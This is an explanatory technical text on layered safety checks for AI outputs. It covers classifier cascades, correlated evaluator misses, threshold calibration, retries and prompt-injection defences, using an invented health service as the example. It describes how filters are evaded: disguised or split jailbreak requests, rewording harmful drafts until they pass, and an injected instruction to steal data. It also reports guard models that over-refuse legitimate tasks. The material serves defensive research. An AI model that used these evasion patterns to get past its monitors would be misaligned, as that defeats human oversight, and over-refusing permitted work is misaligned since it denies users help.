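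These disguises make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were worried by the difference between the attacks, because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability even less.

An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request, replaced the two separate classifiers. It first judges the request alone, then checks the answer every few tokens as the model writes it and stops it if necessary. The user may already have received the beginning, so this protects less than holding back the whole draft until it has been checked. But a harmful request split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble them, and a disguised answer is easier to recognise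 when read with the request that asked for the disguise.

The new arrangement cost about 50% more to run. The old system used a small model to read the answers. The exchange classifier was a larger model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and it had to read both the requests and the answers.

Anthropic tested both systems by paying people to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk success if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Testers had 13 such successes in 695,000 queries against the old system and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the old system's rate.

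Two successes are too few to show how large the improvement was. If both systems were equally strong and each query had the same small chance of success, two or fewer of the 15 successes would still have come against the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

### Making the better check affordable

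Cunningham and colleagues then put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a new one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The small classifier, which costs about a third as much to run, screens all traffic and passes on roughly 10%. A false alarm leads only to another check, so the researchers could tolerate many of them and set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Unlike OpenAI's small classifiers, which select by subject, this one looks for attempts to get past the safeguards.

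The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The updated second classifier alone, with more efficient software, would have reduced compute threefold, so adding the first stage contributed a further factor of about 1.8. The small first-stage classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it read all the traffic.

The final version replaces it with a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a harm score from the generator's activations. The generator has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

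The researchers had to train the probe to score unfinished text. Their training labels applied to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange can begin with a harmless sentence, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score those openings as harmful. So they gave most weight to the passages the probe scored as most harmful, and little to those it scored as harmless. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not get an answer flagged. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks in tests on stored examples, and combining them worked best.

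In those tests, the probe almost matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's than a second external classifier's errors did. The final system therefore gives the probe's and the classifier's scores nearly equal weight when the probe flags an exchange.

| System | Running cost, old system = 100 | High-risk successes | Production traffic refused |
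|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that made the final system answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Nobody in the paid programme found such a method for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The result for the final system is therefore encouraging, but it does not prove that no such method exists.

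The three systems that judge the request and answer together had eight high-risk successes in a combined 993,000 queries. By the same calculation as before, a split at least this favourable would occur about 4% of the time if they were no stronger than the old system. This is better evidence for judging exchanges than any single comparison, but it doesn't isolate the effect, because the researchers also changed the questions and rewards for the last two systems.

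The savings are much clearer than the gain in robustness. A customer who rents a model can copy the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade, but not the probe.

The refusal rates are limited evidence about false alarms, because they come from different periods and models and include correct refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the original version published in 2025. But their own copy of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

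A health service should also expect a much higher rate than 0.05%. These classifiers rarely handle borderline cases, because few people ask a chatbot anything close to how to make a nerve agent, but such cases are routine for an evaluator that looks for unsafe medical advice.

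## Combining verdicts when evaluators make the same mistakes

How well a decision rule works depends heavily on whether the evaluators make their mistakes on the same drafts.

### Three decision rules

Suppose three evaluators look for the same kind of harm. Each misses 10% of harmful drafts and stops 2% of harmless ones. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another.

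| Decision rule | Harmful drafts missed | Harmless drafts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 10% | 2% |
| Veto: one failing verdict stops the draft | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Majority: two failing verdicts stop it | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| Unanimity: only three failing verdicts stop it | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

Under the veto rule, a harmful draft gets through only if all three evaluators miss it, which has a probability of 0.1³. A harmless draft gets through only if all three pass it (0.98³, or 94.1%), so the rule stops the other 5.9%. Under the majority rule, a harmful draft gets through if two or three evaluators miss it:

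3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Under unanimity, it gets through unless all three catch it, which gives 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

The majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single evaluator. Whether the veto rule is preferable to the majority rule depends on what happens to a stopped draft. If 200 of the invented health service's 100,000 daily drafts are harmful, the veto rule misses about one every five days and stops 5,869 harmless drafts a day. The majority rule misses 5.6 harmful drafts a day and stops 118 harmless ones. Compared with the majority rule, the veto rule causes about 1,065 extra false alarms for each additional harmful answer it prevents. That may be acceptable if a stopped draft usually passes after a rewrite, but not if every one goes to a nurse.

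This comparison applies only to evaluators that answer the same question. If one checks doses, another checks tone and a third checks the crisis number, a majority rule would release a reply with a dangerous dose as long as its tone and crisis number were acceptable. Evaluators that check different things each need a veto, at least for serious harms. A builder can also combine the rules, for instance by having three evaluators vote on the dose and blocking the reply if the dose fails that vote.

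### When misses overlap

A subtle error in a dose is hard for any evaluator to spot, so independence is often unrealistic. The correlation φ (phi) measures how strongly two evaluators tend to miss the same drafts. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated by writing 1 for each harmful draft that an evaluator misses and 0 for each one it catches. If the two evaluators miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the harmful drafts, then

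P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + φ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

When φ is 0, only the first term remains, and the miss rates multiply. If each evaluator misses 10% of harmful drafts and φ is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5 percentage points. The share of harmful drafts that get past both evaluators is then 5.5% instead of 1%. The second evaluator still catches 90% of all harmful drafts, but only 45% of those that the first one missed.

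Under a veto rule, overlap in the evaluators' false alarms is an advantage because they stop fewer harmless drafts in total. Two evaluators that each stop 2% of harmless drafts together stop 4.0% if their errors are independent, but only 3.0% if the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.5.

A low φ can be misleading when one evaluator is much better than the other. If one misses 1% of harmful drafts and the other 10%, φ cannot exceed 0.30, even if the weaker evaluator misses every harmful draft that the stronger one misses. A builder should record the joint miss rate as well as φ.

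The same formula applies across stages. In the invented health service, triage misses 50 of the 1,000 risky messages. We estimated earlier that the evaluators would catch 90% of the resulting drafts and miss five, but that assumed their errors were independent of triage's. If φ between triage and the evaluators is 0.3, they miss about 25. The extreme case of shared errors is using one scorer both to steer the generator and to judge its drafts.

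### Choosing a second evaluator

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap among five checks on actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. Verdicts on actions combine in the same way as verdicts on drafts. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Yang used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked.

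| Pair of checks | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' figures give a correlation between their misses (φ) of about 0.43, while φ for the rules and the judge is close to zero. Yang also converts the results into a number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the typical single miss rate. For the two judges this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third as much as an independent one would have.

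Judges from different companies still tended to miss the same cases. A DeepSeek model's misses had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with those of the four other judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, but only 0.06 with those of the rules.

An evaluator's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much it will add to a pipeline. Yang took each possible group of three judges and counted how many dangerous actions an extra check caught that the group had missed. The rules caught between 17 and 28, and the remaining judge caught between 0 and 13. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, so the pipeline as a whole was no safer.

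A builder should therefore judge a candidate evaluator by how many harmful drafts it catches that the existing ones miss. This takes a large test set. If the existing evaluators miss 5% of harmful drafts, a set of 200 contains only about ten missed drafts on which to test the candidate.

The good result for rules has limits. The standard rules did not cover actions involving cloud services and software infrastructure, and they missed 53% of the dangerous cases there. Even when two checks make independent errors, one that misses half of the dangerous cases will miss about half of those the other lets through. On another team's test set, where every check missed most cases, the rules and the judges missed many of the same ones. Nobody was trying to evade the checks in either test, and an attacker who knew the rules could avoid them.

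Yang also does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent. For one pair, the data were compatible with anything from a moderate tendency to miss different actions to a strong tendency to miss the same ones. Rules are still a sensible first addition to a pipeline that relies on model-based evaluators, if the rules cover the harms the service faces.

The decision rule also needs a policy for verdicts that are neither pass nor fail. One judge answered "review", meaning that a person should decide, for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if "review" counted as a catch and 9.8% if it did not. Changing how "review" was counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. If a pipeline has nobody available to review, such verdicts should count as misses when its performance is measured.

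### Hard cases

Evaluators can miss the same drafts without having any flaw in common. Suppose that one harmful draft in ten is hard to recognise. Each evaluator misses 73% of the hard drafts and 3% of the others, which is still 10% overall. Within each group, the evaluators' errors are independent. Two evaluators then both miss

0.1 × 0.73² + 0.9 × 0.03² = 5.4%

of harmful drafts, which corresponds to a φ of 0.49. If the builder sorts the drafts by difficulty and calculates φ separately for each group, it falls to zero.

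Sorting the drafts explains the correlation but does not prevent a single miss:

| Decision rule | Harmful drafts missed, independent errors | Harmful drafts missed, one in ten hard |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| Unanimity | 27.1% | 17.7% |

With 200 harmful drafts a day, the veto rule now releases about eight a day instead of one every five days. The people who receive those answers are equally at risk whether the evaluators share a flaw or the drafts are hard to judge, so an operator has to plan for the joint miss rate.

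The best remedy depends on why the evaluators make the same mistakes. If two evaluators share a flaw, replacing one of them may help. If the drafts are hard for every evaluator of that kind, adding a fourth lowers the miss rate only from 3.9% to 2.8%. Giving the evaluators information they lack or sending doubtful cases to a person may work better.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to separate these causes in a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. The stack consisted of:

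- a filter for improbable text and another for unusual tokens;
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters;
- two probes that read the generator's activations at different depths;
- an instruction that encourages the generator to refuse;
- a method that runs several altered copies of the request and takes a vote.

For each of 100 harmful requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran automated searches for wording that would get a harmful answer past each safeguard separately. They ran every search three times. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

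The searches mostly succeeded on the same requests because the model answered some harmful requests more readily than others, so this overlap is weak evidence of shared blind spots. Even two searches against the model with no safeguards had an average φ of 0.62. Adjusting for the differences between requests reduced the average φ among the 15 pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. With Llama-2, which refuses more often, the reduction was only 34%.

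Yang's estimates of how much difficulty contributed to the excess joint misses by judges of agent actions ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty was measured and "review" verdicts were counted. Neither study shows that a shared flaw causes the rest, because the measure of difficulty may be incomplete.

The correlations between the seven safeguards cannot be used directly in the formula for joint misses, because the formula requires both checks to judge the same text and each search produced different wording. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts. The text filter and the shallower probe had a φ of 1 only because neither blocked any of the prompts, while the guard model blocked 786. Before calculating correlations, a builder should check how often each evaluator stops a harmful draft that would otherwise have reached the user.

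### Measuring the checks together

Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared estimates from separate tests with the performance of the complete stack. The guard model blocked almost everything, so they tested the other six safeguards without it as well. They estimated how often the six would fail together by counting the requests on which all six had failed when tested separately.

| Outcome | Estimate from separate tests | Measured with the stack running |
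|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, six safeguards | 47% | 57% |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |

The model answered 74% of the harmful requests with no safeguards and 65% with the best of the six safeguards alone. With all six combined, it answered 57%, far more than the 14% predicted by multiplying their separate failure rates.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the safeguards. Part of the gap probably comes from chance in the searches. Two searches against the same unprotected model, each succeeding on 74% of requests with a φ of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67%. Counting only the requests on which six separate searches all succeeded lowers the estimate for the same reason.

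The refusals are stronger evidence of interactions, because the complete stack refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that no safeguard had refused when running alone. The instruction to refuse and the method that alters the request both change what the generator receives, so together they can produce a refusal that neither causes separately. Triage instructions and steering can also interact this way because both change the draft, whereas evaluators that only read a finished draft cannot.

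The guard model alone allowed harmful answers to 3% of the harmful requests and refused 26% of the harmless ones. With all seven safeguards, these figures were 2.3% and 83%. The reduction in harmful answers was too small to distinguish from chance. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because the harmless requests came from a benchmark that matches them to harmful ones, but the extra safeguards still did too little to justify the added refusals.

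One good guard model may not be enough. When a different automated search generated the requests, the guard model's failure rate rose from 3% to 19%, even though this search made about a thirtieth as many attempts. An evaluator's strength and how often it makes the same mistakes as other evaluators both depend on the drafts and requests it checks.

### When voting cannot help

A rule for combining verdicts helps little if every evaluator is weak. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools on 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled the messages and found hazards, such as a child's overdose or a problem in pregnancy, in 165 of them. The tools judged incoming messages, so they belong to triage, but the arithmetic of combining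 their verdicts is the same as for checks of a draft.

Claude Opus 4.7, instructed to escalate when in doubt, caught 49 of the 165 hazards, a sensitivity of 0.297. Flagging a message when either Claude or Gemini 3.1 Pro raised an alarm left the sensitivity unchanged, because Gemini caught only three hazards and Claude had caught them all. Even if Gemini had instead caught three hazards that Claude missed, the pair would have caught only 52, a sensitivity of 0.315.

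GPT-5.5 is a more informative model to pair with Claude, because it caught 53 hazards when used alone. The published results imply that Claude also caught 39 of these, so acting on an alarm from either model would catch 63 hazards, or 38%. If their errors were independent, the pair would catch about 86, or 52%. The correlation between their misses is 0.66. Adding GPT-5.5 to Claude would also raise the number of flagged harmless messages from 237 to about 320.

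Basu and colleagues then tried 217 ways of combining 13 tools by voting or averaging scores, and 156 cascades in which two tools both had to flag a message. None reached their target of 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Flagging a message when at least three tools flagged it gave the best balance, with 68.5% sensitivity and 57.5% specificity.

Lowering the requirement to two tools raised sensitivity to 93.9% but sent 88% of all messages to a clinician. Choosing 88% of the messages at random would catch about 88% of the hazards, so the tools' contribution was small. The remaining 244 messages still contained ten hazards, a rate of 4.1%, compared with 8.25% among all messages. A service that can review nearly everything may find this useful for setting priorities, but on this evidence it cannot safely leave the other messages unread.

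### Setting thresholds on held-out drafts

The builder must choose thresholds using drafts that played no part in training or tuning the evaluators. Risk control is a statistical method for doing this while keeping the average error rate below a target. To limit misses, the builder can proceed as follows:

1. Collect *n* harmful drafts that experts have labelled, and choose a target miss rate α (alpha).
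2. Run all the evaluators and the decision rule on these drafts at different thresholds, counting how many drafts get through.
3. Choose the most lenient threshold for which (misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no greater than α.

The formula adds one to the number of misses in case the next draft is also a miss. With 200 harmful drafts and a target of 5%, the threshold can allow up to nine misses, since 10/201 is just under 5%. With fewer than 19 harmful drafts, the threshold cannot meet that target even with no misses.

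This guarantee holds on average over the sets of drafts the builder might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses more than 5%. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is no higher than 5%, the builder can allow only four misses among the 200 drafts.

The builder needs to count misses after applying the decision rule, because three evaluators that each miss 10% of harmful drafts could jointly miss anywhere from none to 10% of them. Counting the harmful drafts that get past the complete set accounts for correlation, so the builder doesn't need to estimate φ. If each evaluator has its own threshold, the builder can link the thresholds to a single strictness setting and calibrate that. The same procedure can limit false alarms if the builder uses harmless drafts, though one setting may not meet the targets for both misses and false alarms.

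Thresholds are harder to set when an evaluator checks the answer as the model writes it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) considers monitors that raise an alarm based on an indirect signal of safety. Such a monitor has to react quickly, without labels for the text it is checking. It can also raise a false alarm at many points in one answer, as triage can over a long conversation. The builder should therefore calibrate the threshold on the highest score that each complete held-out answer reaches, not on the scores of separate passages.

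### What repeated verdicts can guarantee

A language model may give different verdicts when a pipeline asks it about the same text several times. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) describes a system designed to deal with this randomness. It has three model-based reviewers in sequence, for first screening, risk assessment and compliance. Each can label a text safe or unsafe, or pass it to the next reviewer. If all three pass it on, the text goes to a clinician.

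At each stage, the system queries the model repeatedly, drops any label that falls clearly behind the leading one, and accepts the last label left. If it reaches its call limit first, it passes the text on without choosing a label.

The number of calls needed depends on how consistent the model is. To identify the most frequent label with a probability of at least 1 − δ, a fixed number of calls is enough if it is at least

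2 ln(2/δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the difference between the shares of the two most frequent labels. With δ at 5%, a model that answers "safe" 80% of the time and "unsafe" 20% needs 21 calls. If the split is 55% to 45%, it needs 738.

The guarantee concerns the label the model gives most often, which may be wrong. If the model labels a dangerous text safe 80% of the time, more calls make the system more likely to accept it. Voting over repeated calls to one model removes random mistakes but leaves systematic ones, as it does with evaluators whose errors are strongly correlated.

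In one test, on 161 texts about suicide and self-harm, every version that returned verdicts labelled between 28% and 30% of the unsafe texts as safe, whether it made one call or more than 80. Karnam and Joshi attribute this to errors in the dataset, and some of the texts labelled unsafe were appropriate refusals by a chatbot. But in a second test, every version missed the same five of 50 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. Two of these posts expressed distress indirectly, in ways that a clinician might have recognised but the written criteria did not cover.

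In the first test, false alarms fell from 15.9% with a single call to 9.5% with the best setting, which used between 80 and 90 calls per text. The dataset had so few safe texts that this drop amounts to about three fewer errors and could be due to chance.

Karnam and Joshi also claim that the system's total errors grow only logarithmically with the number of patients it handles. That total counts only cases where the system departs from the model's usual label. If the usual label is wrong for 28% of unsafe texts, those misses grow in proportion to the number of unsafe texts.

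### When the users change

Risk control works only if future drafts resemble the held-out ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their probes' thresholds to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. At that threshold, one probe blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the benchmark. The probe's score depended on the type of text as well as on harm, and the benchmark contained a different type of text from the general instructions.

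Differences in how people write can affect misses just as much. Basu and colleagues also tested their models on 41 scenarios written by physicians. The real messages used simpler language and far more colloquialisms than these scenarios.

| Model | Sensitivity, scripted scenarios | Sensitivity, real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 1.8% |

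The scripted set contained only 27 hazards, but the differences are too large to be explained by its size. Giving Claude similar labelled examples with each message raised its sensitivity to 100% on the scripted set and lowered it to 21.8% on the real messages. A builder who tested only on the scripted set would have adopted a change that made Claude miss more hazards in real messages.

A guarantee about the average miss rate can also fail when the mix of users changes, even if the miss rate for each group stays the same. Suppose the evaluators miss 2% of harmful drafts in English and 17% in Hindi. If a fifth of the harmful drafts are in Hindi, the overall miss rate is 5%, which meets the target even though Hindi speakers have less protection than that figure suggests. If the share rises to half, the overall miss rate becomes 9.5%.

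Evaluators' error rates can also change. Yang ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 as judges of agent actions, though under somewhat different conditions. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless ones. Sonnet 5 missed 95 and wrongly flagged four. In an earlier collection with different instructions and larger batches, a model recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had flagged only six harmless actions, so the way a pipeline presents cases can also change the error rates. Different judges' misses still overlapped to a similar degree in all these collections.

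A builder should recalibrate after changing an evaluator, its instructions or the way it receives drafts, and after opening the service to new users. Each large group of users needs its own calibration, with its own harmful examples. Risk control cannot support a 5% target for a new group until that group has at least 19 labelled harmful drafts. Until then, the service needs another safeguard, such as human review of that group's high-risk messages.

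## Deciding what happens to a rejected draft

When the decision rule stops a draft, the user is still waiting for a reply. The pipeline can respond in five ways:

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No safe answer to the request exists | A person in danger may get no help | The request, the rule that excluded it and the refusal |
| Send a fallback | The user needs something now, but no draft is acceptable | It ignores the details of the message | Every failed draft, its verdicts and the version of the fallback |
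| Rewrite the faulty part | The draft has one clear fault, such as a missing crisis number | Other sentences may depend on the faulty part | The text before and after, the fault and the new verdicts |
| Generate again with the evaluator's reasons | The fault runs through the draft, or the verdict may be a false alarm | A harmful draft gets another chance to pass | Each draft, its verdicts, the feedback and the attempt number |
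| Pass to a person | The risk is serious and someone can reply in time | It causes delay and takes staff time | What the person received, what they decided and when they replied |

What to do with a rejected draft depends largely on whether the problem is in the request or only in the draft. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a three-year-old, and the draft states an adult dose. The question is reasonable, and refusing would deny the parent help because of the generator's mistake, so it is better to generate a new draft with the children's dosing table in the prompt. If someone asks how to hide an overdose from their family, no rewording would make an answer acceptable. But that person may be in danger, so showing a crisis message or handing the conversation to a nurse is better than a bare refusal.

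A rewrite is safest when a program only adds approved text. For example, the rules of Lyu and colleagues added a line to most replies recommending a professional. Deleting text is riskier. If a program removes the dose from "take two tablets and repeat every four hours", the user still reads an instruction to repeat something. Every evaluator should check the rewritten draft, even those that passed the original, because the change may have introduced a new fault.

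### Why retries weaken a filter

Each new draft is another chance for a harmful answer to get past the evaluators. Suppose that a draft is harmful with probability *p*. The evaluators catch a harmful draft with probability *d* and stop a harmless one with probability *f*, independently each time. One attempt then ends in a stop with probability

*s* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The pipeline releases a harmful draft at the first attempt with probability *p*(1 − *d*). For this to happen at the second attempt, the evaluators must have stopped the first draft, so the probability is *s* × *p*(1 − *d*). Adding up *n* attempts gives

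*p*(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*ⁿ) / (1 − *s*).

With unlimited retries, *s*ⁿ shrinks to zero and the formula becomes

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a check catches 90% of harmful drafts (*d* = 0.9) and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones (*f* = 0.05). If each draft has a 5% chance of being harmful (*p* = 0.05), unlimited retries raise the chance of a harmful release from 0.50% to 0.55%. If each draft has a 90% chance of being harmful (*p* = 0.9), the chance of a harmful release rises from 9% with one attempt to about 22% with three and about 49% with unlimited retries.

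An average harm rate does not show this difference. Suppose the invented health service produces 100,000 first drafts a day, of which 200 are harmful. All 200 come from 222 requests with *p* = 0.9, and the other requests always produce harmless drafts.

| Attempts allowed | Harmless requests left without an answer, per day | Harmful answers released, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,989 | 20 |
| 2 | 249 | 36 |
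| 3 | 12 | 50 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 108 |

Retries correct false alarms very effectively, which is a good reason to allow some. But the second column overstates the benefit, because false alarms tend to recur. An evaluator that rejects an explanation of overdoses written for a nursing student will probably reject the next version too.

The service can get most of the benefit of retries by allowing them only for messages that triage doesn't flag. Suppose triage flags 95% of the 222 dangerous requests, and the service allows one attempt for flagged messages and three for the rest. It then releases about 21 harmful answers a day and leaves about 148 harmless requests unanswered.

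About 326 conversations a day, including the dangerous requests, would end without an accepted draft. At three minutes each, they would take nurses about 16 hours in total. If the service instead passed every rejected first draft to a nurse, that would take nearly 260 hours.

### How similar drafts and feedback change the result

Real drafts are not independent, because the generator may repeat the same advice in different words, and feedback from an evaluator may change both the advice and how easy it is to detect. The table shows the effect of this dependence over three attempts for a request with *p* = 0.9.

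| What happens after the first rejection | Harmful release within three attempts |
|---|---|
| The generator repeats the same draft and the verdict stays the same | 9% |
| Feedback lowers *p* to 0.2 | 11% |
| Feedback lowers *p* to 0.2 but also lowers *d* to 0.5 | 18% |
| Drafts and verdicts are independent | 22% |
| The advice never changes, but new wording can change the verdict | 24% |
| Feedback lowers *d* to 0.5 and leaves *p* unchanged | 62% |

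Repeating an identical draft wastes computation but adds no risk if the evaluator is consistent. Rewording harmful advice until it passes is much worse, because with unlimited attempts the 24% would rise to 90%, the same as with no evaluators.

Feedback should therefore describe the harm rather than the words that triggered the verdict. "This gives a child an adult dose" identifies what the generator should correct, whereas "Remove the phrase 'two tablets'" may only produce "a couple of pills", which the evaluator might miss. A second evaluator that does not contribute to the feedback provides some protection. If it catches 80% of harmful drafts independently and checks every retry, the 22% falls to about 12%.

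*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) offers some evidence that specific feedback helps. Raheem compared three ways of replacing biased words in English and Urdu text: picking the best of several candidates, revising after a judge model's critique, and having the generator check its own choice against written principles. Revising after a critique worked best, raising the average fairness score by up to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model that wrote the critiques also scored the results, so part of the gain may reflect better agreement with that model. Each revision takes one call to the generator and two to the judge, so a draft revised three times takes four generator calls and seven judge calls, including those for the first version.

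### Rewriting answers before release

AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, revises every reply, whether or not it has a fault. It plans what to ask or explain, drafts a reply, and revises the draft against a set of quality criteria before sending it (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*). The three steps take a few seconds. A separate part of AMIE writes treatment plans by producing four drafts and merging them, which is meant to take no more than a minute.

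In a blinded study with 100 simulated patients, specialists rated AMIE's overall plan as appropriate after 95% of first visits, compared with 72% for primary care physicians. This result is for the complete system, so it doesn't show how much the refinement step contributes. In automated simulations, AMIE's combination of extra steps substantially improved its history-taking with Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, but brought little or no improvement with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A builder should test whether refinement still helps the current generator before running it on every reply. Refinement also cannot replace an evaluator, because it revises the reply without deciding whether to release it.

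*PromptGuard a structured framework for injection resilient language models* (Alzahrani, 2026) describes a defence against prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document overrides the model's instructions. The system filters the input, separates the developer's instructions from the user's text, has a second model check the answer, and finally rewrites unsafe phrasing. This last layer softens commands and adds disclaimers while staying close to the original meaning.

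Those rules suit an answer that is correct but too forceful, not one that is dangerous. A rewriter following them could turn "you should double your dose" into "some studies suggest doubling your dose", which keeps the danger and invents evidence for it. It would also soften "must" and "avoid", which a health service needs for warnings such as "you must call an ambulance".

The rewriting layer acted on 14% of answers. The complete pipeline cut successful attacks from 28.1% to 4.5% and added 7.2% to the response time, but Alzahrani acknowledges that rewriting did not directly reduce the attacks. Its benefit is in tone and clarity, which are harder to measure. The paper is inconsistent about which drafts reach this layer. In one passage, PromptGuard discards drafts that fail the check and rewrites those that pass, but in the worked example it rewrites a draft that failed. A pipeline that rewrites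 failed drafts has to check them again afterward.

### Giving feedback to an agent

Agents are language models that use tools, for instance to send email or change files, and a pipeline can check each planned action before the tool runs. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAD, a system for tasks that are only partly harmful. If an agent is summarising a user's messages and one contains an instruction to steal data, the agent should ignore that instruction and finish the summary.

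TRIAD's guard model, Tri-Guard, reads the task, the history and the planned action, then chooses one of three responses:

- "Proceed" lets the tool run.
- "Refuse" tells the agent to decline the whole task.
- "Update" returns written feedback on the user's goal, the agent's reasoning and the security problem. The agent revises its plan and Tri-Guard checks it again.

Sun and colleagues tested TRIAD on 2,040 combinations of a legitimate task and an attack, with four agents. The table averages results across attacks placed in the user's request and attacks placed in a tool's output.

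| | Attack succeeded | Original task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74% | 28% | 5% |
| TRIAD with an untrained guard model | 5% | 26% | 57% |
| TRIAD with Tri-Guard | 10% | 69% | 20% |

Both guards use the same base model, Qwen3.5-9B, so comparing them shows the effect of the training. The untrained model mostly stopped attacks by refusing the task. Tri-Guard learned to ask for a revision instead, which let the agent complete many more tasks but also let through about twice as many attacks. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on what the agent's tools can do, so it may suit an agent that searches a library but not one that transfers money.

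After a first "update", 93.4% of cases needed only one revision to reach "proceed" or "refuse", and 2.5% reached the limit of three. A low limit therefore loses few tasks. For one of the agents, Qwen3-32B, the checks and revisions raised the average time per step from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, and the slowest step took 27.54 seconds. With TRIAD, this agent also refused 17% of a separate set of harmless tasks, up from 1%.

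### Steering back to safety

Stopping the model can be dangerous, for example when it is driving a car toward an obstacle. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReGuard, a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with one intended to lead back to safety. It draws on control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system within limits.

The method starts with a margin that measures the distance from failure. For a shopping agent, the margin is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on:

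*V* = max over strategies (min over time of the margin).

If *V* is negative, the agent can no longer avoid failure. ReGuard learns to estimate this value for each possible action. It allows the agent's choice if the value is positive and otherwise replaces it with an action that has a better value, so the same model detects danger and selects the recovery.

In the shopping test, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout and had to bring the total under $50. Removing low-priced items reduced the total each time but could still leave the cart over budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training for the task. The small model underlying ReGuard succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to establish a difference.

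The driving simulations are more informative. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a classifier that stopped the car when it predicted that the next action would cause a failure. The classifier had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation ended when it intervened. It did not help the car reach its goal more often. Adding a recovery strategy barely helped, because the classifier often detected danger too late for the car to recover. ReGuard reached the goal most often with every agent tested. A check meant to trigger recovery therefore has to act earlier than one that only triggers a refusal.

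In another test, ReGuard wrote advice to a simulated driver, which is closer to what a chatbot does. It gave advice at 62% of steps, and the driver's success rate rose from 45% to 64%. However, the researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured whether ReGuard could word the advice persuasively, not whether it could work out what to do.

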